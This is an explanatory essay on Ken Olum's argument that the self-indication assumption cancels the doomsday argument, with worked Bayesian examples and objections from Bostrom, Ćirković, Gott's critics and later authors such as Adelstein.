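# Ken Olum's defense of the self-indication assumption against the doomsday argument

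## How does Olum cancel the doomsday argument?

The doomsday argument is a philosophical argument, based on probability, about how long humanity will last. Some 60 to 70 billion people have lived so far. Our place in the order of births would be ordinary if humanity died out fairly soon, but surprisingly early if trillions more people are still to come, since we would then be among the first tiny fraction of all humans. Defenders of the argument conclude that an early end is a good deal more probable than we would estimate from the risks of war, asteroids and epidemics alone.

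The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the doomsday argument around 1980 but never published it. The philosopher John Leslie published it from 1989 onwards and gave it its fullest treatment in his book *The End of the World* (1996). Ken Olum, a cosmologist at Tufts University, answered it in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), which the *Philosophical Quarterly* published in 2002. He claims that Carter and Leslie use only half of the relevant evidence. They consider your place in the sequence of human births but leave out the fact that you are in it at all, which favors a long future exactly as strongly as your place favors a short one.

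### The argument from birth rank

A person's birth rank is their place in the order of all human births. To make a forecast from a low birth rank, one needs some way to measure how surprising the rank is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named the principles on both sides of this dispute, opened *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) with an example of two urns, given here with Olum's figures scaled down. Suppose one urn holds 200 numbered balls and the other 200,000. Someone draws a ball at random from one of the urns, but you don't know which, and it is number 60. The chance of drawing that ball is one in 200 from the small urn and one in 200,000 from the large one. The draw is a thousand times more probable if the urn is small, so you should now think the small urn much more likely.

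The self-sampling assumption (SSA) lets the doomsday argument treat us as if we had been drawn at random from an urn. In their reply to Olum, *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković write that "one should reason as if one were a random sample" from the observers in one's reference class. For the doomsday argument, we can take this class to be all past, present and future humans, excluding people who might have existed but never do. Bostrom and Ćirković add that SSA is a rule for setting probabilities and doesn't imply a physical lottery or a "stochastic time-traveling stork" dropping observers into history.

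Olum assumes that 60 billion people have been born so far and, for simplicity, considers only two futures. In the short one, humanity dies out after a total of 200 billion births. In the long one, the total reaches 200 trillion. He leaves the starting probabilities open, so we can suppose that, after looking at the known dangers, you give the short future a 10% chance and the long one 90%. These are your priors, the probabilities you hold before taking your birth rank into account.

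Bayes's rule then tells you how to revise them. Multiply each prior by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence, and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(\text{short}\mid\text{rank})=\frac{P(\text{rank}\mid\text{short})\,P(\text{short})}{P(\text{rank}\mid\text{short})\,P(\text{short})+P(\text{rank}\mid\text{long})\,P(\text{long})}$$

Under SSA, your chance of having any particular rank is one in 200 billion if the future is short and one in 200 trillion if it is long. The first chance is a thousand times the second, so the posterior probability of a short future, meaning its probability after you take your rank into account, is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1000), or 99.1%. It has risen from 10% even though you have learned nothing new about any danger.

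The size of the jump depends on the ratio between the two populations. If the long future held 2 trillion people instead of 200 trillion, the ratio would be ten and the 10% would rise only to about 53%. With Olum's figures, though, even someone who initially gave a short future a one-in-a-thousand chance would end up giving it even odds.

### Adding the fact of existence

Olum accepts SSA, as Bostrom and Ćirković point out, and he accepts this arithmetic but disputes its starting point. The 10% came from an assessment of risks such as wars and asteroids, which left out the fact that you exist. A history with a thousand times as many people offers, in Olum's phrase, a greater "chance to exist at all". Olum would therefore multiply the prior of each history by the number of people in it before considering your birth rank.

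Bostrom calls this principle the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under its loose form, your existence favors hypotheses with many observers over hypotheses with few, other things equal, but the form doesn't specify by how much. Olum needs the exact form, in which the extra weight a hypothesis receives is proportional to its number of observers.

In the example, the short future gets a weight of 0.1 × 200 billion, or 20 billion, and the long one gets 0.9 × 200 trillion, or 180 trillion. This makes the odds 9,000 to 1 against the short future and lowers its probability from 10% to about 0.01%. The birth rank is a thousand times more probable if the future is short, so taking it into account changes the odds to 9 to 1 against and returns the probability of the short future to exactly 10%.

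The starting figure makes no difference to this, as a few other priors show:

| Prior for the short future | After birth rank alone | After existence alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 91% | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

The general formula is short. Let *a* be any hypothesis about humanity's future and N(*a*) the total number of people who ever live if it is true. SIA contributes a factor of N(*a*), the birth rank contributes a factor of 1/N(*a*), and so

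$$P(a\mid\text{rank})\;\propto\;\frac{1}{N(a)}\times N(a)\times P_{\text{prior}}(a)\;=\;P_{\text{prior}}(a)$$

The population cancels out, and this holds for any number of hypotheses and any prior. A person's birth rank still rules out histories too short to contain it, so someone with a rank of 60 billion knows that the human total is not 50 billion. The relative probabilities of the remaining histories are the same as they were at the start.

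Counting people shows the same thing without algebra. The long future contains a thousand times as many people as the short one, but each history has exactly one person with your birth rank. Once you know your rank, you know you are not one of the extra people in the long future, so they no longer give that hypothesis an advantage.

The cancellation depends on strict proportionality. If existence favored a hypothesis only by the square root of its population, the long future would gain a factor of about 32 but still lose a factor of 1,000 from birth rank, and a 10% prior for the short future would rise to 78%. A less than proportional preference for populous hypotheses would therefore weaken the doomsday argument without removing it.

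Olum concludes from the calculation only that the risk of an early end is whatever a sober study of the possible disasters indicates. He warns at the end of the paper that those disasters are serious enough to work against. He also acknowledges that his result depends entirely on SIA, which needs its own defense because it treats people who might have existed on a par with people who do.

### Who found the cancellation first

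The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks made this reply in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 1992, ten years before Olum's paper appeared in the same journal, and Olum does not claim to have been first. In his notes to the *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, Bostrom gives Dieks priority but adds that the original paper did not explain the idea very clearly and lacked the calculation showing that the cancellation is exact. In *The Probability of Doom* (2001), Dieks later called the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", meaning that the update is legitimate but does not make an early end more probable than we ordinarily think.

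The exact result came from the physicists Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* They distinguished the probability that a populous history occurs from the probability that we find ourselves in one, which are easy to confuse. In the worked example, the first probability is 90% for the long future, and the second is 99.99% under SIA. Learning that we are among the first hundred billion or so humans reduces the second probability, as Carter and Leslie said it should, but only to 90%, the same as the first.

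Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *No One Knows the Date or the Hour*, reached the same conclusion by a slightly different argument. They grant Carter and Leslie that our existing *now* favors "Doom sooner", but hold that our existing *at all* favors "Doom later". In simple cases the two effects cancel. For more complicated cases, they suggest using non-standard probability measures, which depart from the usual rules for adding up infinitely many probabilities. Bostrom and Ćirković think that Bartha and Hitchcock found the cancellation independently, which is consistent with their paper citing neither Dieks nor Kopf, Krtouš and Page.

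Others had worked out the mathematics before Olum wrote. Bostrom and Ćirković, who reject his conclusion, credit him with addressing the objections to SIA itself, when earlier authors had been content to note that SIA cancels the shift. These objections include Bostrom's story of a "presumptuous philosopher" who uses SIA to settle a question in cosmology without an experiment.

### Gott's argument from past duration

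Olum also argued against a separate doomsday argument by J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, who measured time instead of counting people as Carter and Leslie did. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would stand. He reasoned that nothing made the date of his visit special, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life. If a quarter of its life had passed, its future would be three times as long as its past, and if three quarters had passed, its future would be a third as long. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

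Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, moved to 95% confidence for the scientific version. If you observe something at a random moment of its life, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls outside the first and last 2.5%, in which case its future duration is between 1/39 and 39 times its past duration. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so by Gott's reckoning we have between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years left.

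Olum finds two mistakes in Gott's argument, drawing on a 1994 letter to *Nature* by P. Buch and a longer critique by the physicist Caves, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). The first is that Gott left out the prior. Assuming that we observe a thing at a random point in its life doesn't give us a probability for its lifetime unless we also have some idea of how long such things tend to last. Gott replied to his critics with a "vague prior", in which the probability of a lifetime T falls off as 1/T, so a lifetime of 1 to 10 years is as likely as one of 10 to 100 years. Olum thinks nobody believes this about ordinary things. Gott had suggested cutting the prior off at 10^5,000,000 years, and with that limit, the chance that a newly built Berlin Wall would last between one year and 100,000 years is one in a million.

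The second mistake, which parallels the dispute about SIA, is to ignore that long-lived things are more likely to be in progress when you come along. Suppose that every year one thing begins that will last a year and another that will last a century. After a century, a visitor on any given day will find a hundred of the second kind for each one of the first. The prior therefore needs an extra factor of T, which Olum calls the anthropic factor. The chance of catching a thing at one particular age is proportional to 1/T, so the two factors cancel, just as N(*a*) and 1/N(*a*) did. From the past duration you learn only that the total is at least that long. Anything else you believe about the total has to come from what you already knew about things of this kind.

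A radioactive nucleus is an example in which physics supplies the prior. The lifetimes of nuclei of a given element follow an exponential curve, so a nucleus that has survived an hour has the same chance of surviving the next minute as one formed a second ago. If you find such a nucleus and learn its age, the right forecast for its remaining life is therefore the standard one. Using Gott's 1/T without the anthropic factor wrongly shifts the forecast towards early decay. Caves shows that Gott's full rule, which includes a vague prior, also fails here, but in the opposite direction. For an excited atom with a mean life of 20 minutes that is now 15 minutes old, Gott's rule gives a one in five chance of lasting another hour, while the decay law gives one in twenty.

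Olum is more confident in this correction than in the one he makes to Carter and Leslie, and he has reason to be. Short-lived and long-lived nuclei both exist, and a visitor encounters more of the long-lived ones. But only one of humanity's two possible futures will happen, so the corresponding step for people needs an argument.

Gott's forecasts have nonetheless done well, and any critic has to explain why. On the day his *Nature* paper appeared, he applied the formula to the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. Gott reported that 36 had closed by late 1997, all within the predicted limits. *Kiss of the Spider Woman* had been open for 24 days when he made the forecast and ran for another 765, within its limit of 936.

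To find out why, Olum took the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990 from the Internet Theatre Database. He stopped at 1990 so that the shows would have had time to close. Under the vague prior, each doubling of the running time should hold an equal share of the shows. The actual shares peak at around 50 to 100 days and then drop steeply. Past the peak, excluding a few very long runs, the density of running times T falls roughly as T to the power −1.7.

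Gott's two mistakes together produce something very close to that. His vague prior contributes one factor of 1/T, and the missing anthropic factor leaves a second 1/T in place, so his forecasts follow T to the power −2. The correct forecast follows the true distribution, T to the power −1.7. For a show already past the peak, the difference is small. The fitted curve gives it about a 62% chance of running at least as long again, while Gott gives it 50%. His rule does worse for very young shows. It gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within another 156 days, but in Olum's data the chance is only 78%. (Olum's preprint has "44 days" here, but his sum, 4 × 39 = 156, is for a show four days old.) Few of the shows in Gott's sample were that new, so the sample was unlikely to reveal this weakness.

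A high success rate over many cases also does not show that Gott's formula is right when you know how long a leader has held power or a species has existed. Gott later tested the formula on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993 and found a success rate of 94.55%, with one case still open. Caves had already shown that the formula is correct for someone who knows that a thing is in progress but does not know its age. So about 95% of the forecasts, averaged over new and long-established leaders, should come true whatever the distribution of terms in office, as long as the date was not a special one.

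Gott's method gives a gloomier forecast for humanity when it uses births instead of years. It predicts that between 1.8 billion and 2.7 trillion people are still to come, which at the current birthrate means no more than about 19,000 years. Olum replies that the corrected calculation returns the prior, and that a sensible prior for our species looks nothing like a smooth curve in T. He expects it to have two peaks, one for a collapse fairly soon and one for a very long future if we survive and settle the galaxy. He thinks the number of people who lived before anyone could build a weapon able to destroy the species has little bearing on which of the two we are headed for.

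## Why count people who might have existed?

Olum uses God's coin toss, a thought experiment known from Leslie and Bostrom, to isolate the assumption that possible people count in the same way as actual ones. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or talk to anyone in another room. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

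Leslie and Bostrom put the probability of heads at 99%. The coin is fair, so they start at 50%. You were certain to get a room number from 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, but had only a one in 100 chance of it if the coin landed tails, so Bayes's rule gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005). Olum puts the probability at 50%. He thinks you should have been 99% confident of tails before you looked at your number, because there are a thousand places where you could be if the coin landed tails and only ten if it landed heads. Learning that your number is between 1 and 10 then brings the odds back to even.

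Both sides agree that if God creates both groups without tossing a coin, you should think you are a hundred times more likely to be in the large group than the small one. They also agree that learning your number is 10 or lower makes the two groups equally likely. Olum claims that it makes no difference if a coin decides which group exists. Leslie and Bostrom think it makes a great difference, because the people in the other group never exist.

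### A random draw or a reserved place

Olum moves the coin toss into a laboratory, where each answer is right for one design of the experiment. You are one of, say, a million volunteers, all in separate waiting rooms. In the random design, the experimenter tosses the coin and then picks volunteers at random, ten after heads or a thousand after tails. Your chance of being picked is one in 100,000 after heads and one in 1,000 after tails. If she comes for you, you should be 99% confident of tails, and being put in a low-numbered room brings you back to 50%. In the guaranteed design, she promises you a place whatever the coin shows and finds nine or 999 others to join you. You should therefore stay at 50% when she arrives, and being put in a low-numbered room then raises the probability of heads to 99%.

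Nobody disputes either calculation. The disagreement is over which of the two designs resembles being born.

Olum argues that God's coin toss can't be the case with a guaranteed place, because not everyone can have that guarantee. The experimenter can promise places to ten people at most, since only ten take part after heads. After tails, at least 990 of the thousand had no promise, so they can't use the reasoning that leads to 99%. In God's coin toss, everyone has the same information and should reach the same answer. Knowing that you exist doesn't give you the guarantee either. A volunteer picked by lot can also see that she is in her room, but that doesn't mean she was bound to be there. You would have the guarantee only if God had to create you in particular, however the coin fell.

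This counts heavily against anyone who thinks their own existence was guaranteed, but a defender of SSA need not think so. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, gives each outcome of a similar coin toss a prior probability of 50% because the coin is fair, without reserving a place for anyone. The random design also has a weakness, because volunteers who are not chosen can notice that nobody came for them, whereas people whom God never creates do not exist to notice anything. Olum has shown that a reserved place is a bad model of birth, but he still has to show that a lottery is a good one.

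Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, defends comparing your existence to winning a lottery, since many things could have gone differently so that your parents had some other child. Gerig supposes that there are N possible people and that each act of creation picks one of them at random. Your chance of existing is then about 10/N if God creates ten people and 1,000/N if he creates a thousand, as SIA requires. But your chance grows in proportion to the number of people created only while N is far larger than that number. Once the draws greatly outnumber the possible people, you are almost certain to exist, and adding more people hardly improves your chances.

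Olum has another argument that doesn't depend on room numbers. Suppose tails produces 10 billion people and heads produces a smaller number that you know. If possible people count equally, the probability of heads shrinks smoothly towards zero as that number does. On Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning, the probability is 50% whether heads produces a billion people or one, but drops to zero if heads produces nobody, since you could not exist in that case.

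The jump is odd, but a believer in SSA can accept it. A world with one observer differs from an empty one, where nobody is there to wonder about the coin. And if heads produced its single person only with some probability *p*, the SSA answer would be *p*/(1 + *p*), which falls continuously to zero as *p* does.

### Chimpanzees, aliens and quantum mechanics

Olum has a stronger argument involving facts that should have no bearing on the coin. Suppose heads produces ten humans, and tails produces ten humans in the first ten rooms and 990 chimpanzees in the others. You are human. Olum says that the probability of heads is 50%. Under SSA, the answer depends on your reference class. If it includes chimpanzees, you might have been one, and the fact that you are human raises the probability of heads to 99%. If it excludes them, perhaps because they can't follow philosophical arguments, the probability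 stays at 50%. SSA therefore makes the probability of heads depend on what chimpanzees' minds are like, even though you already know that you are not a chimpanzee.

SIA gives 50% whether or not you count the chimpanzees. Counting them makes tails a hundred times more likely at the start, and finding that you are human removes that advantage. This is probably Olum's best argument, because it doesn't depend on any account of how people come to exist. Bostrom and Ćirković don't defend the version of SSA most vulnerable to it. They agree with Olum that SSA has counterintuitive consequences when the reference class contains all observers, and that SIA cancels them. They propose instead a reference class that can change with what you know.

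Bostrom holds that if the universe contains many civilizations, some brief and some lasting, we should expect to be in a lasting one, which offsets the doomsday argument. Olum objects that our forecast for humanity would then depend on whether aliens exist, even in regions that can never have contact with ours. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, a separate critique of SIA, Ćirković distinguishes regions whose light has not reached us yet from those beyond the event horizon, whose light never will. He sees no difficulty in counting observers in the first kind of region but considers it unclear whether to count those in the second, so he calls Olum's objection inconclusive.

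Ćirković also argues that if only observers inside the horizon count, SIA favors universes without a horizon, which have more observers to count, whereas astronomers have had evidence since 1998 that our universe has one. But Olum never restricts the count in this way, and without the restriction SIA makes no such prediction. Another of his objections is that SIA favors $10^{99}$ observers in a typical planetary system over a billion, although no star could supply enough energy for that many observers to think. This objection is easier to answer, because a hypothesis that physics rules out has a prior of zero, and SIA can't raise it however many observers the hypothesis implies.

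The dispute over quantum mechanics is harder to settle. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. If God's coin toss were a quantum event, both groups would exist, and even defenders of the doomsday argument would say 50%, whereas they say 99% if only one outcome happens. Olum finds it strange that the likelihood of a disaster should depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics, when the physical processes that might destroy us don't depend on our interpretation.

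Cosmologists would face the same ambiguity if they used a quantum description of the whole universe to predict what we should observe. Olum says they should include the observers in all branches, weight each observer by the quantum probability of their branch, and treat themselves as a random draw from the weighted total. The prediction is then the same whether the other branches are real or only possible.

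Bostrom and Ćirković would welcome evidence that bears on the interpretation. They imagine a cosmological theory with two possible worlds. World A has $10^{10}$ observers and nearly all of the probability. World B has $10^{50}$ observers and a probability of only $10^{-30}$. Suppose we find that we live in World B. If only one world is real, the chance of this was $10^{-30}$. If both are real, we should have expected it, because World B's population multiplied by its probability is $10^{20}$, against about $10^{10}$ for World A. Finding ourselves in World B would therefore be overwhelming evidence for many worlds, and finding ourselves in World A would be strong evidence for a single one. Under Olum's rule, neither discovery would be evidence about the interpretation, since World B has the same weighted share of observers whether one world is real or both are.

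Ćirković notes a growing view that many-worlds is a different theory from standard quantum mechanics, not just another way to read it, and there is nothing odd about having evidence for or against a theory. This answers only half of Olum's complaint. Our place in the universe may be evidence about quantum theory, but it is much less clear why quantum theory should change humanity's prospects when both versions give every disaster the same chance. Ćirković adds that SIA isn't neutral either, because many-worlds contains far more observers and SIA should therefore favor it. This is correct if we simply count observers, but with Olum's weights, splitting reality into more branches doesn't increase the total.

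If God repeats the toss many times, the disagreement disappears. About half of the groups are small and half are large, and all of them exist, so Leslie's own reasoning gives someone in the first ten rooms nearly even odds. His 99% applies only to a coin tossed once. Leslie accepts this and says that in such cases we must not consider which bets would pay in the long run. Olum replies that something is wrong with probabilities that differ so much from the odds at which a person should bet. Suppose everyone in the first ten rooms stakes 99 dollars to win one dollar on heads. Over many tosses, they lose about half of their bets, and their average loss across all bets is about 49 dollars.

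A defender of SSA can say that repetition changes the problem, because it adds real people you might have been. Gerig separately objects that a coin everyone knows to be fair is a poor model for the fate of civilizations, because we don't know how often they destroy themselves. To represent that uncertainty, the coin's bias would have to be unknown, but the set-up fixes it at one half.

### Dice, deer and a supernova

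SSA has stranger results for future events than for a coin that has already landed. Olum imagines a gambler with a pair of fair dice who will spend her winnings on space colonies. If she wins, far more people will eventually live, and she will have been among the earliest of them. SSA therefore implies that she should think her chance of losing is higher than the usual odds for fair dice.

Olum takes a more elaborate case from Bostrom. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. We make a binding plan to colonize space only if the star explodes. Colonization would multiply the number of people who ever live by, say, a thousand. An explosion would then make our low birth ranks a thousand times less probable, so doomsday reasoning reduces its probability from 90% to under 1%. The same reasoning applies even if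 the star exploded, or failed to, long ago and the light is still on its way to us.

In the laboratory, the effect disappears if the experimenter picks people at random. She puts ten random volunteers in the first ten rooms, and the person in room 10 tosses a coin and calls it. If the call is wrong, she fills the other 990 rooms. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms is no evidence about the call, because ten random people are in those rooms either way. To get the supernova result, she must guarantee you a place and also know beforehand whether the call will be right. She can then put you in one of the first ten rooms if the call will be right, and in any of the thousand if it will be wrong. A low room number would then be good evidence of a correct call, but only because she used her foreknowledge of the toss to choose your room. Olum doubts that our attempts to avert a real disaster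 are much like this.

Bostrom accepts a surprising number of these predictions. In his story of Lazy Adam, the first two humans know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants, and they have a foolproof way to have one. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of such a deer is ordinarily one in 10,000. But if none comes, Adam will have been one of the first two people out of, say, two billion, which under SSA has a probability of one in a billion. The odds are then about 100,000 to 1 that a deer will come, and Bostrom agrees that Adam should expect it.

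Bostrom denies that Adam has any power over deer. A falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it, and Adam's decision is likewise only a sign that a deer will come. Someone who knew the same facts but stood outside the reference class would still put the probability of a deer coming at one in 10,000. Bostrom works out what would have happened if a real Adam had tried this by looking for the possible world closest to the actual one in its laws and in its history up to that moment. In that world the deer go wherever they were going anyway, so Adam would almost certainly be wrong to expect one, even though his expectation would be perfectly rational.

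Bostrom compares Adam to an unlucky prisoner. If 90 of 100 prisoners are in blue cells and ten are in red, and none can see the color of their own cell, each should bet on blue, even though ten will lose. Bostrom admits that Adam's case is more complicated, and the comparison doesn't help much. Betting on blue works for nine prisoners in ten, but if Adams in 10,000 separate Edens tried his plan, the deer would turn up for about one of them and the rest would go hungry. Bostrom also grants that under some decision theories, which consider what an act indicates as well as what it causes, a world government should try the same trick against gamma-ray bursts. Olum thinks it simpler to conclude that the reasoning behind such plans is wrong.

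Ćirković defends SSA differently, arguing that even if the supernova plan did amount to backward causation, it would not lead to the paradox that makes time travel suspect, in which a traveler prevents his own journey by killing an ancestor. He also accuses Olum of confusing the physical chance of an event with our degree of belief in it. We don't know everything that determines whether an asteroid will hit us, so evidence about ourselves could change our estimate without changing the asteroid's path. That is reasonable for asteroids, but it does little to resolve the gambler's case. She knows the chances exactly and hasn't thrown yet, so it is hard to see how her birth rank could be evidence about the throw.

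### Does every alternative lead to such predictions?

Adelstein (2024) argues in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (*Synthese*) that anyone who rejects SIA must accept predictions like Adam's. The main example is a machine that will keep humanity going for Graham's number of years, with more than Graham's number of people, unless the next 100 hands in a certain poker game are all royal flushes. Graham's number is finite but far too large to write with ordinary exponents. The chance of 100 royal flushes in a row is about one in $10^{581}$, but the chance of being among the first 110 billion people out of Graham's number is far smaller, so a believer in the doomsday argument should expect the royal flushes.

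Discovering that you are early favors a world with fewer people, and nothing offsets this if a world with more people is no more likely to contain you. A less than proportional preference for large populations wouldn't help here, since even the square root of Graham's number is far larger than $10^{581}$.

Ćirković suggests a possible reply in a note, that SSA should make us doubt the set-up. Perhaps something will prevent the machine, or the world government with its plan, from ever existing. Adelstein responds with a case in which the improbable event is the most likely way for the population to stay small. A bomb will destroy the world if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47, and the world faces few other threats. If survival would mean a thousand times as many people, SSA raises the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95%.

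A more promising way out is to narrow the reference class. If it excludes future people, you could not have been one of them, so it is no surprise that you are early. Adelstein responds by imagining an Adam who doesn't know who he is or when he lives. Adam thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants or has enough to bring the total to 10 billion people. Then a voice from heaven tells him that he is the first human. He was certain to be the first if there are no descendants, but had a one in 10 billion chance of it otherwise, so he should now be almost certain that he will have none. If God adds that he will create Eve, and billions of people through her, unless 20 coins all land heads, Adam should expect 20 heads, even though the chance of that is about one in a million.

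Adelstein argues that Adam can't keep his confidence in the large population at 50% by saying that his reference class shrank when he heard the voice. This would break a basic rule of probability, that you should not expect new evidence to move your belief in a direction you can predict. Before the voice speaks, Adam has roughly a 50% chance of learning that he is one of the later people, which would make him certain of the large population. If learning that he is first would leave him at 50%, he can expect his confidence to rise to 75% on average from learning his rank.

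This is a serious problem, but a different one from having to predict royal flushes. Someone who lets the reference class change with what a person knows, as Bostrom and Ćirković do, can reject that prediction by giving up the usual rule for beliefs about who one is. Adelstein has shown that narrowing the reference class creates a serious problem, but the article claims more than that.

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign probabilities to purely self-locating beliefs, such as a belief about which person in a known world you are. If so, the ignorant Adam need not think himself equally likely to be any of 10 billion people, as Adelstein's calculation assumes. But Olum could not use this reply himself, because his cancellation requires the same equal chances.

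SIA avoids these predictions only for future events. Suppose a poker game a century ago would have led to a vastly larger population if and only if it produced a long run of royal flushes. Adelstein accepts that under SIA you could be confident the run happened, since you would otherwise have been very unlikely to exist. The defense is that we often infer improbable past events from the evidence they left, while a future event can't have left any. But in the poker case the only evidence is that you exist, and Olum's critics deny that this is evidence for a large population.

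## Does the presumptuous philosopher refute the self-indication assumption?

Critics of SIA think it favors theories with many observers so heavily that ordinary evidence can hardly outweigh this effect. John Leslie made an early version of this complaint using a theory about planets. The astrophysicist L. S. Marochnik suggested in 1983 that planets form only near the corotation distance, where stars circle the center of the galaxy at the same rate as its spiral arms. The Sun is close to that distance. Leslie thinks that if Marochnik had proposed his theory before anyone knew this, finding the Sun there would have strongly supported it, and that SIA wrongly implies otherwise.

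Olum answers that Marochnik's theory does gain support, but from a lower starting point. Suppose that 1% of stars are near corotation and that the theory initially seems as credible as a rival on which planets are everywhere. The rival implies a hundred times as many observers, so SIA makes it a hundred times more probable. We were certain to find the Sun near corotation if Marochnik's theory was true, but had only a 1% chance of doing so if the rival was, so the discovery raises the probability of Marochnik's theory from about 1% to 50%.

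Olum admits that it is counterintuitive for a successful prediction to leave a theory at even odds. He compares the case to a universe in which half the galaxies have planets everywhere and half have them only near corotation. Someone living near corotation would have no reason to think her galaxy was one kind rather than the other, because both have the same number of planets there.

Ćirković correctly objects that Olum's only reason for giving Marochnik's theory a low starting probability is that it has few observers, which just restates SIA. Olum has shown that SIA treats the case consistently, but he has given those who doubt SIA no new reason to accept it. Ćirković also worries that SIA would mislead working astronomers. He cites a 1999 study by G. Gonzalez suggesting that stars with planets are chemically unusual, an idea he thinks SIA would have made them neglect. But the Sun's chemistry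 is also evidence, and once astronomers include it, SIA no longer favors a theory merely for adding observers around stars unlike the Sun.

### A trillion to one without an experiment

Bostrom makes the same objection with far larger numbers in his presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. Both describe a finite universe, with $10^{24}$ observers according to T1 and $10^{36}$ according to T2. Theoretical considerations favor neither, so each has a prior of 50%. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment that will rule one of them out when a philosopher tells them not to bother. The philosopher argues that T2 has a trillion times as many observers, so by SIA it is already a trillion times more probable.

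In the doomsday argument, a person's birth rank cancels this kind of advantage. Nothing cancels it here because, as Bostrom and Ćirković point out, the philosopher would need to know his place among all the observers in the universe. His place among humans doesn't tell him that. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that people can run the doomsday argument without knowing their rank even approximately. If he is right, supporters of SIA could reply to Bostrom that the same reasoning could pull the philosopher back towards T1. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defends Bostrom and argues that Monton's argument fails.

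The philosopher responds to evidence, but he needs a great deal of it. If the experiment favors T1 and has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading us, his odds on T2 fall from a trillion to one to a million to one. A second, independent experiment with the same result would bring him to even odds, and a third would make him a million to one in favor of T1. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) thinks that the philosopher would hold out against almost any real evidence, because the chance that the experimenters were fraudulent or incompetent is surely much greater than one in a trillion, and repeating the experiment may not remove it.

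Bostrom makes both universes finite because otherwise, as Ćirković notes, SIA would make a theory with infinitely many observers infinitely more probable than any theory with finitely many, and no experiment could then change the philosopher's mind.

### Olum's replies

Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion, provided the two theories are equally probable before we consider the number of observers. If physicists agreed on a single theory with many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, we would all think it overwhelmingly likely that we were in one of the large ones. Olum sees no reason to think differently when the large and small universes belong to rival theories and only one kind exists. He reasoned the same way about God's coin toss, where he treated possible people like actual ones, so this argument will not persuade anyone who rejected that reasoning.

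His other reply is that the priors may not be equal. Olum imagines a crank who believes that every planet has $10^{10^{100}}$ copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks this is nonsense, but the crank can answer that the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than one in $10^{10^{100}}$. If SIA multiplies his theory's probability by the number of copies, it becomes more probable than the scientists' view. We can avoid this only by giving his theory a prior smaller than one in $10^{10^{100}}$, although it seems strange to be so certain about anything.

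Olum argues that in ordinary life we are as certain as the presumptuous philosopher. If a stranger asks you for a dollar and promises to give you 10 dollars tomorrow, you will probably refuse. Assuming you want to maximize your expected winnings, you must think the chance of being paid is below 10%. You wouldn't put it below one in a million, since people who make such offers are sometimes honest. But you would also refuse if he promised 10 million dollars, so you must think the chance of that payment is below one in 10 million. To keep refusing however much he promises, you have to let the probability of payment fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. Olum suggests that we might treat universes in the same way, so that one a trillion times larger has a prior a trillion times smaller. This would cancel the factor by which the self-indication assumption favors the larger universe,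 and the physicists should then do their experiment.

Ćirković says he would happily give the stranger a dollar if he had no other reason for suspicion. He reports that Olum conceded in correspondence that the example involves a lot of social and economic context and may not be the right analogy. Ćirković prefers the analogy of a slot machine whose workings you don't know, and he would sooner put a dollar into one advertising $1 million than into one advertising $10.

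The slot machine example doesn't fully remove the problem, because someone whose trust never declined as the promised jackpot grew would pay to play for any jackpot, however absurd. But a large promise is suspicious mainly because it is easy to make and gives the stranger more to gain by lying. The crank's number is suspicious for a similar reason, since he could have picked any number, whereas T2's population follows from a theory that physicists reached on other grounds. Priors over an endless list of ever larger universes must eventually shrink, because they have to add up to one, but two particular theories on the list need not have priors inversely proportional to their sizes.

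### Penalizing size and penalizing observers

Bostrom and Ćirković call Olum's suggestion the OLUM-prior and find no good justification for it. They argue that Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are better, doesn't support it, because scientists use the razor against unnecessary assumptions and mechanisms, not against large quantities of matter or space. Cosmologists show no preference for small universes, and most probably think the universe is infinite. Bostrom's story also stipulates that theoretical considerations make T1 and T2 about equally likely. Unless that stipulation is incoherent, we can ask what SIA implies in such a case, whatever the right prior for our own universe is.

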